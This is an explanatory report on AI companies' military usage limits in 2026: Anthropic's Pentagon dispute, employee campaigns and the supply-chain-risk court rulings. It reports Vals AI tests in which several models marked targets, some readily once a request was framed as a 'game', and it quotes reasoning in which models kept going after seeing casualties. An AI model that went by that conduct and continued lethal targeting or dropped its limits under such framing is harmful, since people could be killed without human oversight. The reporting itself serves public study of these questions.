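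A developer that refuses also withholds its engineers. The 2025 contracts paid for engineers to build and adapt systems with the military, and downloading a model doesn't provide them. A refusal is therefore more likely to delay or degrade a military use than to prevent it. In the two-company example, this means a developer can avert less harm by refusing, even if every other closed-model developer refuses too.

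### Meta, Helsing and the Chinese developers

Meta was not among the eight companies in May. It had opened its downloadable Llama models to American national security agencies in November 2024, and Fortune named it in 2025 among the technology companies moving into military work. Its absence from the list doesn't show that it refused, because the Pentagon can download and run its models without a new agreement. Meta couldn't recall a downloaded model if it changed its mind. NEWSru.co.il lists Meta among the developers whose models Vals AI tested, and all the tested models marked targets at least sometimes.

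The German defence company Helsing sells battlefield AI and says its Clarity platform includes human review of targets, according to EconoTimes. That resembles the condition Anthropic wanted on weapons. But Helsing is describing a feature of one product, whereas a red line would commit it to refusing customers who want the feature removed. Human review may also be a selling point, since Helsing's main customers are armed forces and many European governments want it.

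The models of two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), give some idea of what a buyer could use if every American company refused. In the second Vals AI experiment, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted in its reasoning that an image seemed to show casualties, then continued "that's fine, just report". Kimi K3.1 Pro's reasoning included "Must not overthink safety". Both models then reported people below. These quotations are single examples, and the American models mostly continued with the task too. The Pentagon is very unlikely to put a Chinese model on a classified network. Other armed forces and armed groups do not share that reluctance, and Vals AI was most concerned about users outside governments.

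The table below compares the companies in late 2026. "Marked targets" means a model did so in at least some of Vals AI's trials.

| Company | Public policy | Known contract term | Model behaviour | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | Refused "all lawful uses"; no current Pentagon agreement | Marked targets readily; often stopped after simulated strikes, unless they looked like a game | Relaxed other limits, kept two; models became more willing |
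| OpenAI | Three red lines, with looser principles on weapons since July 2026 | All lawful purposes, with a clause against deliberately tracking Americans | Rarely marked targets on a plain request, usually did for a "game" | Looser, though it tightened the surveillance clause in March 2026 |
| Google | Case-by-case weighing of benefits and risks | Any lawful government purpose; "should not" wording on surveillance and weapons | Marked targets | Looser; dropped its bans in February 2025 |
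| xAI (SpaceX) | No known military red line | Reportedly all lawful uses, without restrictions | Marked targets | No known limit to relax |
| Microsoft | Accepts military work; bars facial recognition for US police | "Lawful operational use"; details unpublished | Depends on the model it hosts | Little change on military work |
| Amazon, Nvidia, Oracle | No known military red line | "Lawful operational use"; details unpublished | Depends on the model they host | New classified agreements in 2026 |
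| Reflection | No known military red line | "Lawful operational use"; details unpublished | No public model by July 2026 | New supplier |
| Meta | Allows US national security use | Not among the May 2026 signers | Marked targets | Looser since November 2024 |
| Helsing | Describes human review of targets in its Clarity platform | Unpublished | Outside the reported tests | No known change |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | No known limit that could stop a user who has the weights | None with the Pentagon | Continued after seeing casualties | No known change |

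## Can staff hold a common line when their companies do not?

Employees of Google and OpenAI publicly agreed on military limits while their companies negotiated separately with the Pentagon. This did not stop either company from signing. It probably added to the criticism that led OpenAI to reopen its contract, and it made some Pentagon officials more wary of Google.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

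The main effort across company lines was an open letter that employees of both companies signed in the days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic. The signers asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Keeping the demand narrow probably helped, because people who supported most military work could sign alongside people who opposed all of it.

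The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. They verified that every signer currently worked at Google or OpenAI but let signers withhold their names from the public, and about half did, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Outsiders had to trust the organisers' verification of those signatures.

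Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed by the afternoon of Thursday 26 February. Engadget soon counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. Hvylya reported that nearly 100 people from OpenAI had signed within hours of Altman announcing his own deal. By 10 March Nolan put the total at nearly 900. Even if all of them had worked at Google, they would have been less than half a percent of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees. But most of those employees don't build AI models, so the share among those who do was presumably much higher.

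Other workers wrote letters with different demands. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) describes one in which unions and campaign groups at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft asked the companies to refuse the Pentagon's terms and to disclose what they sold to immigration agencies. The signers of *An open letter to the Department of War and Congress* asked the Pentagon to withdraw the designation. MeriTalk reported that they included people from OpenAI, Slack, IBM and Cursor. That letter dealt only with the punishment, so someone could sign it without wanting any limit on military AI. In the two-company example, staff who wrote to their own employers were trying to raise r, the loss from accepting unrestricted use, while those who wrote to the government were trying to lower P, the penalty for holding out alone.

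### What the letter could make known

Employees of Google and OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". Some evidence supports this. Hegseth told Amodei that week that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, while Michael was negotiating with Altman.

The signers added that the strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". That is true in an assurance game but false in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company accepts even when it is certain its rival will refuse.

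TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the signers' aim of creating "shared understanding and solidarity", and a public letter is a good way to do this. Everyone who read it knew that people at the other company could read it too, which is how common knowledge forms, whereas a petition inside Google would have informed only Google's staff. The growing total may also have drawn in cautious colleagues, since an engineer who was willing to sign only after 200 others could see on Thursday that 200 had signed.

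But the letter created common knowledge about what employees wanted, and Altman and Pichai would make the decisions. The signers asked their leaders to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands, as if both companies were already refusing, but Altman had the outline of a deal by Thursday. A Google executive who read the letter on Friday would have learned that many people at OpenAI wanted to hold the line, and might have wrongly concluded that the company would.

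Executives could still have learned from the letter how likely the other company was to hold, because a company whose researchers might leave has more to lose by accepting. Suppose r is 4 at both companies, and Google's estimate of OpenAI's chance of holding rises from 40% to 70% because of the letter. Google would then hold if there were no government penalty, since the threshold is 50%, but a penalty of 5 raises the threshold to 86%, and Google would still accept.

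Once OpenAI had signed, Google's staff had a much harder task. In the example, while a rival holds its red line, staff and customers need only make a company lose more than 3 by accepting. Once the rival has accepted, if the penalty for refusing alone is 5, that loss must be more than 10, the value of all the business. The letter's signers also didn't say what they would do if their leaders ignored them, so an executive could reasonably expect most of them to stay.

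### The employees' brief

On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued the government, 37 employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google asked to file an amicus brief supporting Anthropic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Google workers back Anthropic's US challenge to risk designation*. Jeff Dean was the most senior, and they all signed in a personal capacity. Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that filed the brief for them, summarises it in *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026).

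The employees argued that the concerns behind Anthropic's red lines were legitimate and widely recognised among scientists in the field. They wrote that even the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle" lethal targeting without human control, and that nobody should use them for mass surveillance of Americans. They also said the designation would damage the American industry's competitiveness and public debate about AI. They accepted that there were "various ways to establish these guardrails", so someone could sign while believing that Congress, rather than a supplier, should set the limits.

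The staff's expertise is more relevant to weapons than to surveillance. AI researchers know how often models make mistakes, but whether the government should analyse data it can lawfully buy is mostly a political question. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who directed Project Maven and has no stake in Silicon Valley's reputation, also supported them on weapons. He wrote that no large language model "in its current form" should be considered for a fully autonomous lethal weapon, Bloomberg Government reported.

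In April, after OpenAI had signed its Pentagon contract, OpenAI and Google employees returned to court. They told an appeals court that the designation was arbitrary and that the risks of the disputed uses were "profound", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Google employees support Anthropic's AI 'red lines'* (2026). In June, after Google had signed its own contract, they filed in the California case, according to Briseño's *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* (2026). These filings are the best evidence that staff can hold a common line after their employers have dropped it, but the group was small. Alex Turner, who led the campaign inside Google, says he recruited eight of the 18 DeepMind employees who signed in March, and blames the low number on haste.

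### What gives staff leverage

Researchers who can build frontier models are scarce. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind worries so much about losing people that it has had no layoffs in years. Models also change so quickly that a replacement researcher might still be learning one model when the next arrives. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind researcher who resigned over the lack of human oversight in its military contracts, told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes", though she did not think a strike was close.

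Liguori's resignation had some effect. She published her employment agreement, which barred researchers for life from sharing negative opinions of DeepMind. Steinhorn says the company is now looking to amend those clauses, including in existing contracts. This shows that public embarrassment can move Google's management on a matter where giving way is easy, but it is weak evidence of whether the same pressure could end a contract with the Pentagon.

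A threat to leave is most useful before the company signs a contract, and it works only if the company believes it. Leaving can weaken the opposition, because the people who object most are no longer there to organise. Liguori, for example, had been part of DeepMind's union campaign before she resigned. Other researchers have left over the contracts, but few are known to have done so compared with the hundreds who signed letters.

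Staff can also worry the customer without persuading their managers, as the brief did at the Pentagon. But the customer may then just take the work to a supplier whose employees are quieter, which is the same problem companies face when they refuse. The February letter covered only Google and OpenAI, and xAI had already accepted unrestricted use.

### What weakens it

Scarcity protects a few senior researchers much better than it protects everyone else. A former Google employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers, and that companies thought AI might even replace engineers. DeepMind's union supporters told Steinhorn that they should therefore organise now, before the company can claim that automation makes researchers replaceable too.

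Organising inside a company is also risky. Turner understood that Google disapproved of staff organising in its large internal channels, so he posted his views on the Pentagon's demands in one of them, noted who reacted with a heart, and privately asked those people to sign his petition. More than 125 people reacted. In November, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing frustration in DeepMind's London office over legally binding limits on what staff could say.

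Pi and colleagues found similar obstacles in the 43 disputes over AI they studied. Companies and public bodies often restricted protest, avoided scrutiny, or delayed and made small concessions. Google's silence about its classified contract and its slow handling of Turner's proposal may have innocent explanations, but they left staff little time to object. Pi and colleagues also found that protests depend partly on whether people can identify a tangible harm and who caused it. On a classified network, employees may never learn that their model contributed to an air strike or a surveillance file.

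They advise campaigners to keep up pressure after a company promises a change, and to treat its implementation as a separate stage. OpenAI's employees would find this hard with the surveillance clause their company added in March, because most of them cannot see whether the Pentagon complies with it.

Staff who build general-purpose models also cannot separate military work from other work as easily as Maven's opponents could. An engineer on Maven could refuse to work on software for drone footage and move to another project. A researcher who improves Gemini's reasoning improves it for both schoolchildren and the Pentagon, so refusing to help the military would mean refusing to work on the model at all. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now harm people. A right to decline military projects would not help that researcher, whose work was not on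 a military project.

### A professional association stays silent

A professional association could speak for researchers at every company, including those afraid to sign a letter at work. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a nonprofit founded in 2024, had a good opportunity to do so at its conference in Paris on 25 February, two days before Anthropic's deadline. The chair of its steering committee, Stuart Russell, is a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade.

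Turner was there and asked Russell for a public statement. By Turner's account, Russell agreed to try, and called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" from the stage. Nearly everyone in the hall raised a hand in favor of a statement supporting Anthropic's right to do business. Mark Nitzberg, the interim executive director, said the association would poll its members, and told Turner that it would act if two-thirds agreed. Turner says the association never held the poll or issued a statement.

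Nitzberg gave Turner several reasons. One was lack of time, which Turner accepts, since Russell had always said he would act if time permitted. Another was that Anthropic had already announced its own refusal. Turner finds this unconvincing, and the association still had two months before Google signed. Turner reports no explanation from Russell himself. Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher Turner approached at the conference, declined through his office without giving a reason.

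This account comes from one disappointed campaigner, and an association might sensibly hesitate to take sides in a contract dispute at two days' notice. But other people organised quickly. By 9 March, according to Protect Democracy, more than 30 former defence officials and technology policy specialists, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, had asked Congress to investigate the threat against Anthropic. A statement from the association would not have bound anyone, because AI researchers need no licence and the association could not have disciplined members who ignored it. But it might still have shown Google executives that people well beyond their own staff objected.

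### The union campaign at DeepMind

DeepMind's employees in Britain are seeking a more durable say through a union. Their campaign began in February 2025, when Google dropped its bans on weapons and surveillance, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED. In spring 2026 they asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Computer Weekly reported that 98% of the Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted had backed the move. Fortune (2026) noted that the staff as a whole had not voted, so the figure doesn't establish majority support among them.

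Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that Google rejected the DeepMind UK staff's move to unionise in May but agreed to talks through a public mediation body. The talks left employees feeling that management was not taking them seriously. Google says it has acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of a union. On 12 November the two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot of at least 1,000 people.

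If they win, the organisers plan to demand that Google leave its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. They also want employees to be able to refuse certain work on ethical grounds. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind says a union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts the company accepts. British law gives this argument considerable support, because compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to more. A union could still raise military contracts, and its members could speak collectively instead of relying on anonymous signatures, but Google would not have to negotiate over those contracts.

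The organisers hope that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will follow their example. Organising may be harder in the United States, where only 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, and where, one DeepMind employee told Steinhorn, colleagues worry more about AI threatening human survival than about military contracts. In early December DeepMind's staff were still waiting for a ballot.

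## Can the government lawfully punish a supplier for refusing?

The government can lawfully stop buying from a supplier that refuses its terms. As of late 2026, courts had not settled whether it could do more. One court had allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain, while another had ruled that a parallel exclusion and the wider bans were illegal retaliation. No court had accepted Hegseth's order that military contractors end all business with Anthropic, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it.

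### Why there are two cases

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and each law sends challenges to a different court.

Congress passed the older one, known as section 3252, in 2010 because it feared that global supply chains exposed military networks to attack. The defense secretary can use it to exclude a supplier from national security systems if there is a risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. A company can challenge that decision in an ordinary federal trial court, as Anthropic did in the Northern District of California.

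The newer law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under it and must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The 2018 definition covers "any person", not only an adversary, and includes "manipulate" where the older law has "subvert". Much of the disagreement between the judges is over those words.

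Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. Only the California case also covered Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's post about contractors.

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending the measures before her while the case continued. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Emil Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

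The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The court agreed to hear the case quickly, but Anthropic remained excluded under the 2018 law in the meantime.

### When a customer becomes a regulator

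On 27 August Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled for Anthropic without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the facts that mattered. Her free speech ruling depends on the distinction between government contracting and government regulation. When the government signs or ends a contract, it acts much like any other customer. Courts give it some freedom to react to what a supplier says, balancing the supplier's speech against the government's interest in getting its work done. When the government regulates private parties, it acts as a sovereign, and the Constitution protects speakers more strongly.

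Lin decided that the measures against Anthropic were an exercise of sovereign power. Trump had permanently barred the company from every federal agency, and Hegseth had imposed what Lin called a secondary boycott, which pressures third parties to cut ties with the target. Under Hegseth's wording, a company that makes boots for the Army and uses Claude for its payroll would have to give up either Claude or its Army business, although its payroll has nothing to do with national security. The government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the more lenient test for customers does not apply to actions beyond keeping or ending contracts. Lin added that a public example works by deterring others, presumably "other AI companies and defense contractors" in this case.

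To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same action without the speech, not merely that it could have.

Lin found that the government failed. The Pentagon had accepted the same usage limits for two years, and the record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government had also said in a filing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin treated this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic the penalties.

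Her reasoning protects Anthropic's public explanation of its refusal more clearly than the refusal itself. Anthropic would have lost this part of the case if the Pentagon had proved that it would have punished a silent refusal the same way. A developer that quietly declines the "any lawful use" clause may provoke officials less, but it would have a weaker free speech claim if they punished it anyway.

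Lin said Anthropic would win even under the test for the government as a customer, because the measures went far beyond any reasonable response to a hypothetical risk of sabotage. She had asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and he would not answer yes or no.

### Notice and the sabotage law in California

Lin also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process by damaging its reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work without first giving it notice and a chance to respond. The government could skip those steps only in an emergency.

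A hearing might well have changed the government's case. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government dropped that argument after Anthropic explained in court that it cannot access a model once it is installed. The government argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. But the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it, so Lin saw no reason it could not have heard from Anthropic before acting.

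Lin held that Congress wrote the 2010 law out of concern about covert acts such as hidden malicious code, and that openly insisting on a contract term is quite different. Many of the Pentagon's software suppliers could in theory corrupt an update. Anthropic differed from the others because it had asked questions and publicly explained its refusal.

Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The law requires the secretary to determine that milder measures would not work and explain this to Congress, but his six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any milder measures. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who held a different post and was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it instead and dated it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

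Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had barely developed the argument. She also ruled for some agencies that had taken no relevant action, and for others on one claim because they had taken only interim steps. MeriTalk noted that she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

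### How the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion

On 25 September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, rejected Anthropic's challenge to the other designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length.

The majority first held that the 2018 law's definition covers a risk that any person may "manipulate" how a product is designed or operates so as to "deny" its function, even if that person means no harm. The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

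The majority then applied this definition to Claude's refusals. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain requests, and the court noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing a task, according to Stanciuc. On the majority's reading, a refusal built into the model can deny the Pentagon a function it wants, even if Anthropic discloses it beforehand. Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". The court answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

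This answer deals with a weakness in Michael's memo, but the evidence that Anthropic would alter a new version against the Pentagon's wishes was thin. The government's lawyers in California repeatedly cited an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Lin found no sign of malice or even negligence. The lack of malice matters much more if the law is about sabotage than if motive is irrelevant.

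The majority's definition also seems to cover most AI developers. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests and says it keeps full discretion over its safety mechanisms. If the Pentagon wanted something those mechanisms blocked, OpenAI would also be manipulating a product to deny a function. The secretary would still have to decide that the risk justified exclusion, but the definition would give a developer little protection, so the outcome would depend mostly on his judgment.

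Anthropic had also argued that the Pentagon could have taken milder steps. The court held that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor. This is the best practical argument for a designation, because if the Pentagon had only ended its own contract, Claude could still have reached Pentagon systems inside another company's software.

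However, the Pentagon probably had another way to stop that. In the California case, the Justice Department said the designation under the 2010 law did not stop a contractor from using a general licence for Claude to write software for a national security system. It added that the Pentagon could separately tell contractors not to, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The Pentagon could presumably have written a similar instruction into its contracts without declaring Anthropic a security risk, though this would have taken more work.

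### Why the majority saw no retaliation

The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but it attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential" rather than to that advocacy. In an April order, the same judges had similarly called the refusal the impetus for the designation. The order is reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

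The distinction between a contract term and speech makes sense in principle. A customer can drop a builder who refuses to use the specified steel, even if the builder has publicly defended the refusal. Otherwise, any supplier could turn a commercial disagreement into a constitutional case by making a public statement about it.

It is harder to apply here, because Michael's memo gave both the refusal and Anthropic's dealings with the press as reasons for the designation. Lin concluded that the publicity was decisive, while the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the refusal was. The courts were judging different designations, but Hegseth signed both within a few days and relied on the same memo. The majority's account explains well why the dispute began, but Lin's seems to explain better why the government did so much more than cancel a contract, although most of those other measures were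 not before the D.C. Circuit.

The majority held that urgency allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic before giving it notice and hearing its objections. The Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on 3 June. The majority therefore thought that even if the Pentagon should have given earlier notice under the 2018 law, the mistake had not harmed Anthropic.

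This is hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided the month before. The Pentagon had labelled Hesai a "Chinese military company", and the court held that the company should have had a chance to respond first. The court refused to presume that an earlier response would have made no difference. The Anthropic majority could distinguish its case by pointing to urgency. But the Pentagon had given itself up to six months to remove Claude, so it is less clear that it could not wait a week or two for a written reply. The Pentagon's best answer is that it needed to start immediately because Claude was so widespread that removal would be slow.

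The whole opinion reflects a strong reluctance to overrule military decisions. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao had already questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In September they wrote that balancing the risks was up to the president and the secretary. Lin also accepted that the government deserves deference on national security, but she wanted it to identify some concrete reason to expect sabotage.

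### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the majority had misread "manipulate". The word follows verbs such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which she took to show that Congress meant intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Similarly, if a sign forbids visitors to smash, steal or otherwise interfere with the exhibits, we wouldn't take it to apply to a curator who openly locks a display case.

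Under her reading, the other verbs also serve some purpose. If "manipulate" covered any deliberate influence over what a product does, Congress would hardly have needed to mention sabotage or malice. The definition would also fail to separate dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones, since every software company influences what its product does.

Henderson's interpretation seems more natural, but the majority has a respectable argument in reply. Congress had the 2010 law as a model and chose broader words eight years later, replacing "an adversary" with "any person". The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. But Congress may have made the change only so that officials would not have to prove that a saboteur worked for an enemy. The change does not show that Congress wanted to cover a company that openly states its limits.

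Henderson also wrote that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not think Congress had written the law to punish "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

Party loyalty does not fully explain the split. Republican presidents appointed all three judges (Ars Technica, *Trump-appointed judges refuse to block Trump blacklisting of Anthropic AI tech*, 2026), though Trump appointed only Katsas and Rao.

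### What another developer can expect

A developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms could face anything from a lost contract to a ban on dealing with military contractors, and the legal risk differs for each.

| Government response | What the developer loses | Legal position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End or decline a contract | That customer's business | Generally lawful, unless the government is punishing speech |
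| Exclude it under the 2010 law | Work on national security systems, including as a subcontractor | Lin struck this down for Anthropic |
| Exclude it under the 2018 law | Use of its products in Pentagon systems, including by contractors | The D.C. Circuit upheld this for Anthropic, 2–1 |
| Ban it from all federal agencies | Civilian government business too | Lin ruled against the agencies that had carried out the ban |
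| Forbid contractors to deal with it | Private customers that also supply the military | Lin struck this down, and the government concedes it had no statutory authority |

In the two-company example with r = 4, suppose the penalty, P, is 1 for exclusion from the military supply chain and 5 for a ban on dealing with any military contractor. Without either penalty, a developer needs to be 50% confident that its rival will also refuse. It would need to be 67% confident if it faced exclusion and 86% confident if it faced the wider ban. If both rulings stand, the government can lawfully impose something like the smaller penalty but not the larger one.

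A developer cannot rely entirely on the courts, because officials can act faster. Hegseth's unlawful ban on dealing with Anthropic took effect immediately, and law firms warned military contractors to reconsider their relationships with the company. Lin treated the social media post as a formal decision partly because the Pentagon could have enforced it by quietly giving future contracts to companies that complied. An injunction would do little to recover business that a developer lost because companies were too cautious to sign contracts with it.

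How much a developer gains by suing also depends on which law the government uses. Anthropic won an injunction in California 17 days after it sued. Under the 2018 law, it waited more than six months for a ruling, remained excluded in the meantime, and then lost. An official who wants to exclude another developer now has a good reason to use the 2018 law.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026), the company argues that the majority's definition gives the secretary and other officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors that have shown no hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the required notice by asserting urgency in a single sentence, and that an American company therefore received "less procedural protection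 than purported foreign terrorist organizations". Finally, it says the majority ignored evidence of retaliation in Hegseth's words, such as his attack on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric".

On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request. It was apparently still undecided in early December. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive. That is encouraging for Anthropic, but three cases are not many, and appeals courts turn down most requests of this kind.

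If the full court agrees to rehear the case, it may cancel the September opinion immediately, as it did in December 2025 in a dispute over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to Orrick's *D.C. Circuit grants en banc review, maintains district court injunction* (2025). Other developers would no longer face a binding decision that a contract refusal can justify exclusion. But in the Bureau's case, a trial court's injunction still protected the plaintiffs. Anthropic has no such injunction against the designation under the 2018 law, so it would remain excluded during the rehearing unless the full court suspended the designation.

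## What did refusal cost Anthropic, and what did it gain?

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business, which was a very small share of its revenue, and probably some private contracts. It still grew enormously in 2026, and in November it sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The refusal won it a burst of public goodwill but probably explains little of that growth.

### Lost government business

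The cancelled agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. According to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, told the courts in March that he expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of continuing contracts) from existing and expected Pentagon work. Before the dispute, he had expected all public sector customers to bring in more than half a billion dollars a year in 2026, and several billion within five years.

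The Pentagon took months to replace Claude. By mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers (Fortune, 2026). On 10 September, Pentagon official Emil Michael said it had moved about 90% of its classified work and that he expected to finish that month (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic may have kept some of the revenue during the transition, but the Pentagon was still excluding it in December.

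The ban on civilian agencies lasted four weeks before Judge Lin suspended it. By then, one of Anthropic's partners had switched to a competitor's model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected sales. The suspension allows agencies to return to Anthropic, but an agency that has just installed another model has little reason to switch back.

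### Private customers and the label

A March commentary in Fortune (2026), unsympathetic to Anthropic's red lines, argued that the supply chain risk designation, not the lost contract, was the real threat to the company's business.

Anthropic described this danger differently to different audiences. On 5 March Amodei told customers that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected. Four days later the company went to court, where its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Both statements could be true, because Amodei was describing the legal reach of the formal designation, while Rao was estimating how customers would behave if some of them believed Hegseth's much wider ban on dealing with the company. Rao thought Anthropic could lose between half and all of its revenue from military contractors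 and others that depend on the Pentagon.

The losses that executives had already identified were much smaller. Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, cited disrupted negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million, a paused $15 million contract, and a financial technology company cutting its contract from $10 million to $5 million. With the lost sales at the Food and Drug Administration, the total is about $300 million if none of the items overlap. Nearly all of that was business that Anthropic hoped to win or that had only been delayed. The $5 million cut was the clearest loss of existing business with a stated size.

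Anthropic's lawyer told Lin at a hearing on 10 March that more than 100 business customers had also contacted the company with doubts about continuing, according to ArcaMax. Even companies that wanted to keep Claude faced some expense. Microsoft, which had built Anthropic's products into services it sold to the Pentagon, complained in its brief that contractors faced urgent compliance costs, S&P Global reported.

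Anthropic's executives had a reason to predict large losses, because the company had to show serious harm to get the penalties suspended. The judges in Washington accepted that it would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), although they refused to suspend the designation before them. But Rao's estimate assumed that all the government's measures would stay in force, and Lin suspended the broadest ones less than three weeks after Anthropic sued.

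The injunction could help isolate the penalty's effect. If customers had delayed signing because they feared the wider ban, they should have resumed in April, and sales to military contractors should have recovered more sharply than sales to companies with no Pentagon business. Anthropic could check this against its own sales records. Its total revenue is too crude a measure, because revenue from new customers could easily offset the revenue it lost.

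### The warnings to investors

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share-sale prospectus made public on 26 October, Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that customers might delay or drop purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes another warning, that the company's views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action".

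Anthropic's prospectus warned that the company "may experience material revenue losses" from the government's actions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The warning alone is weak evidence of harm, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to avoid being sued over an omission. The word "may" is a little more informative. A company that has already suffered a material loss takes a legal risk if it tells investors the loss is only possible, so Anthropic's lawyers probably didn't think the losses had reached that level by October. However, a loss of several hundred million dollars might not count as material for a company this size.

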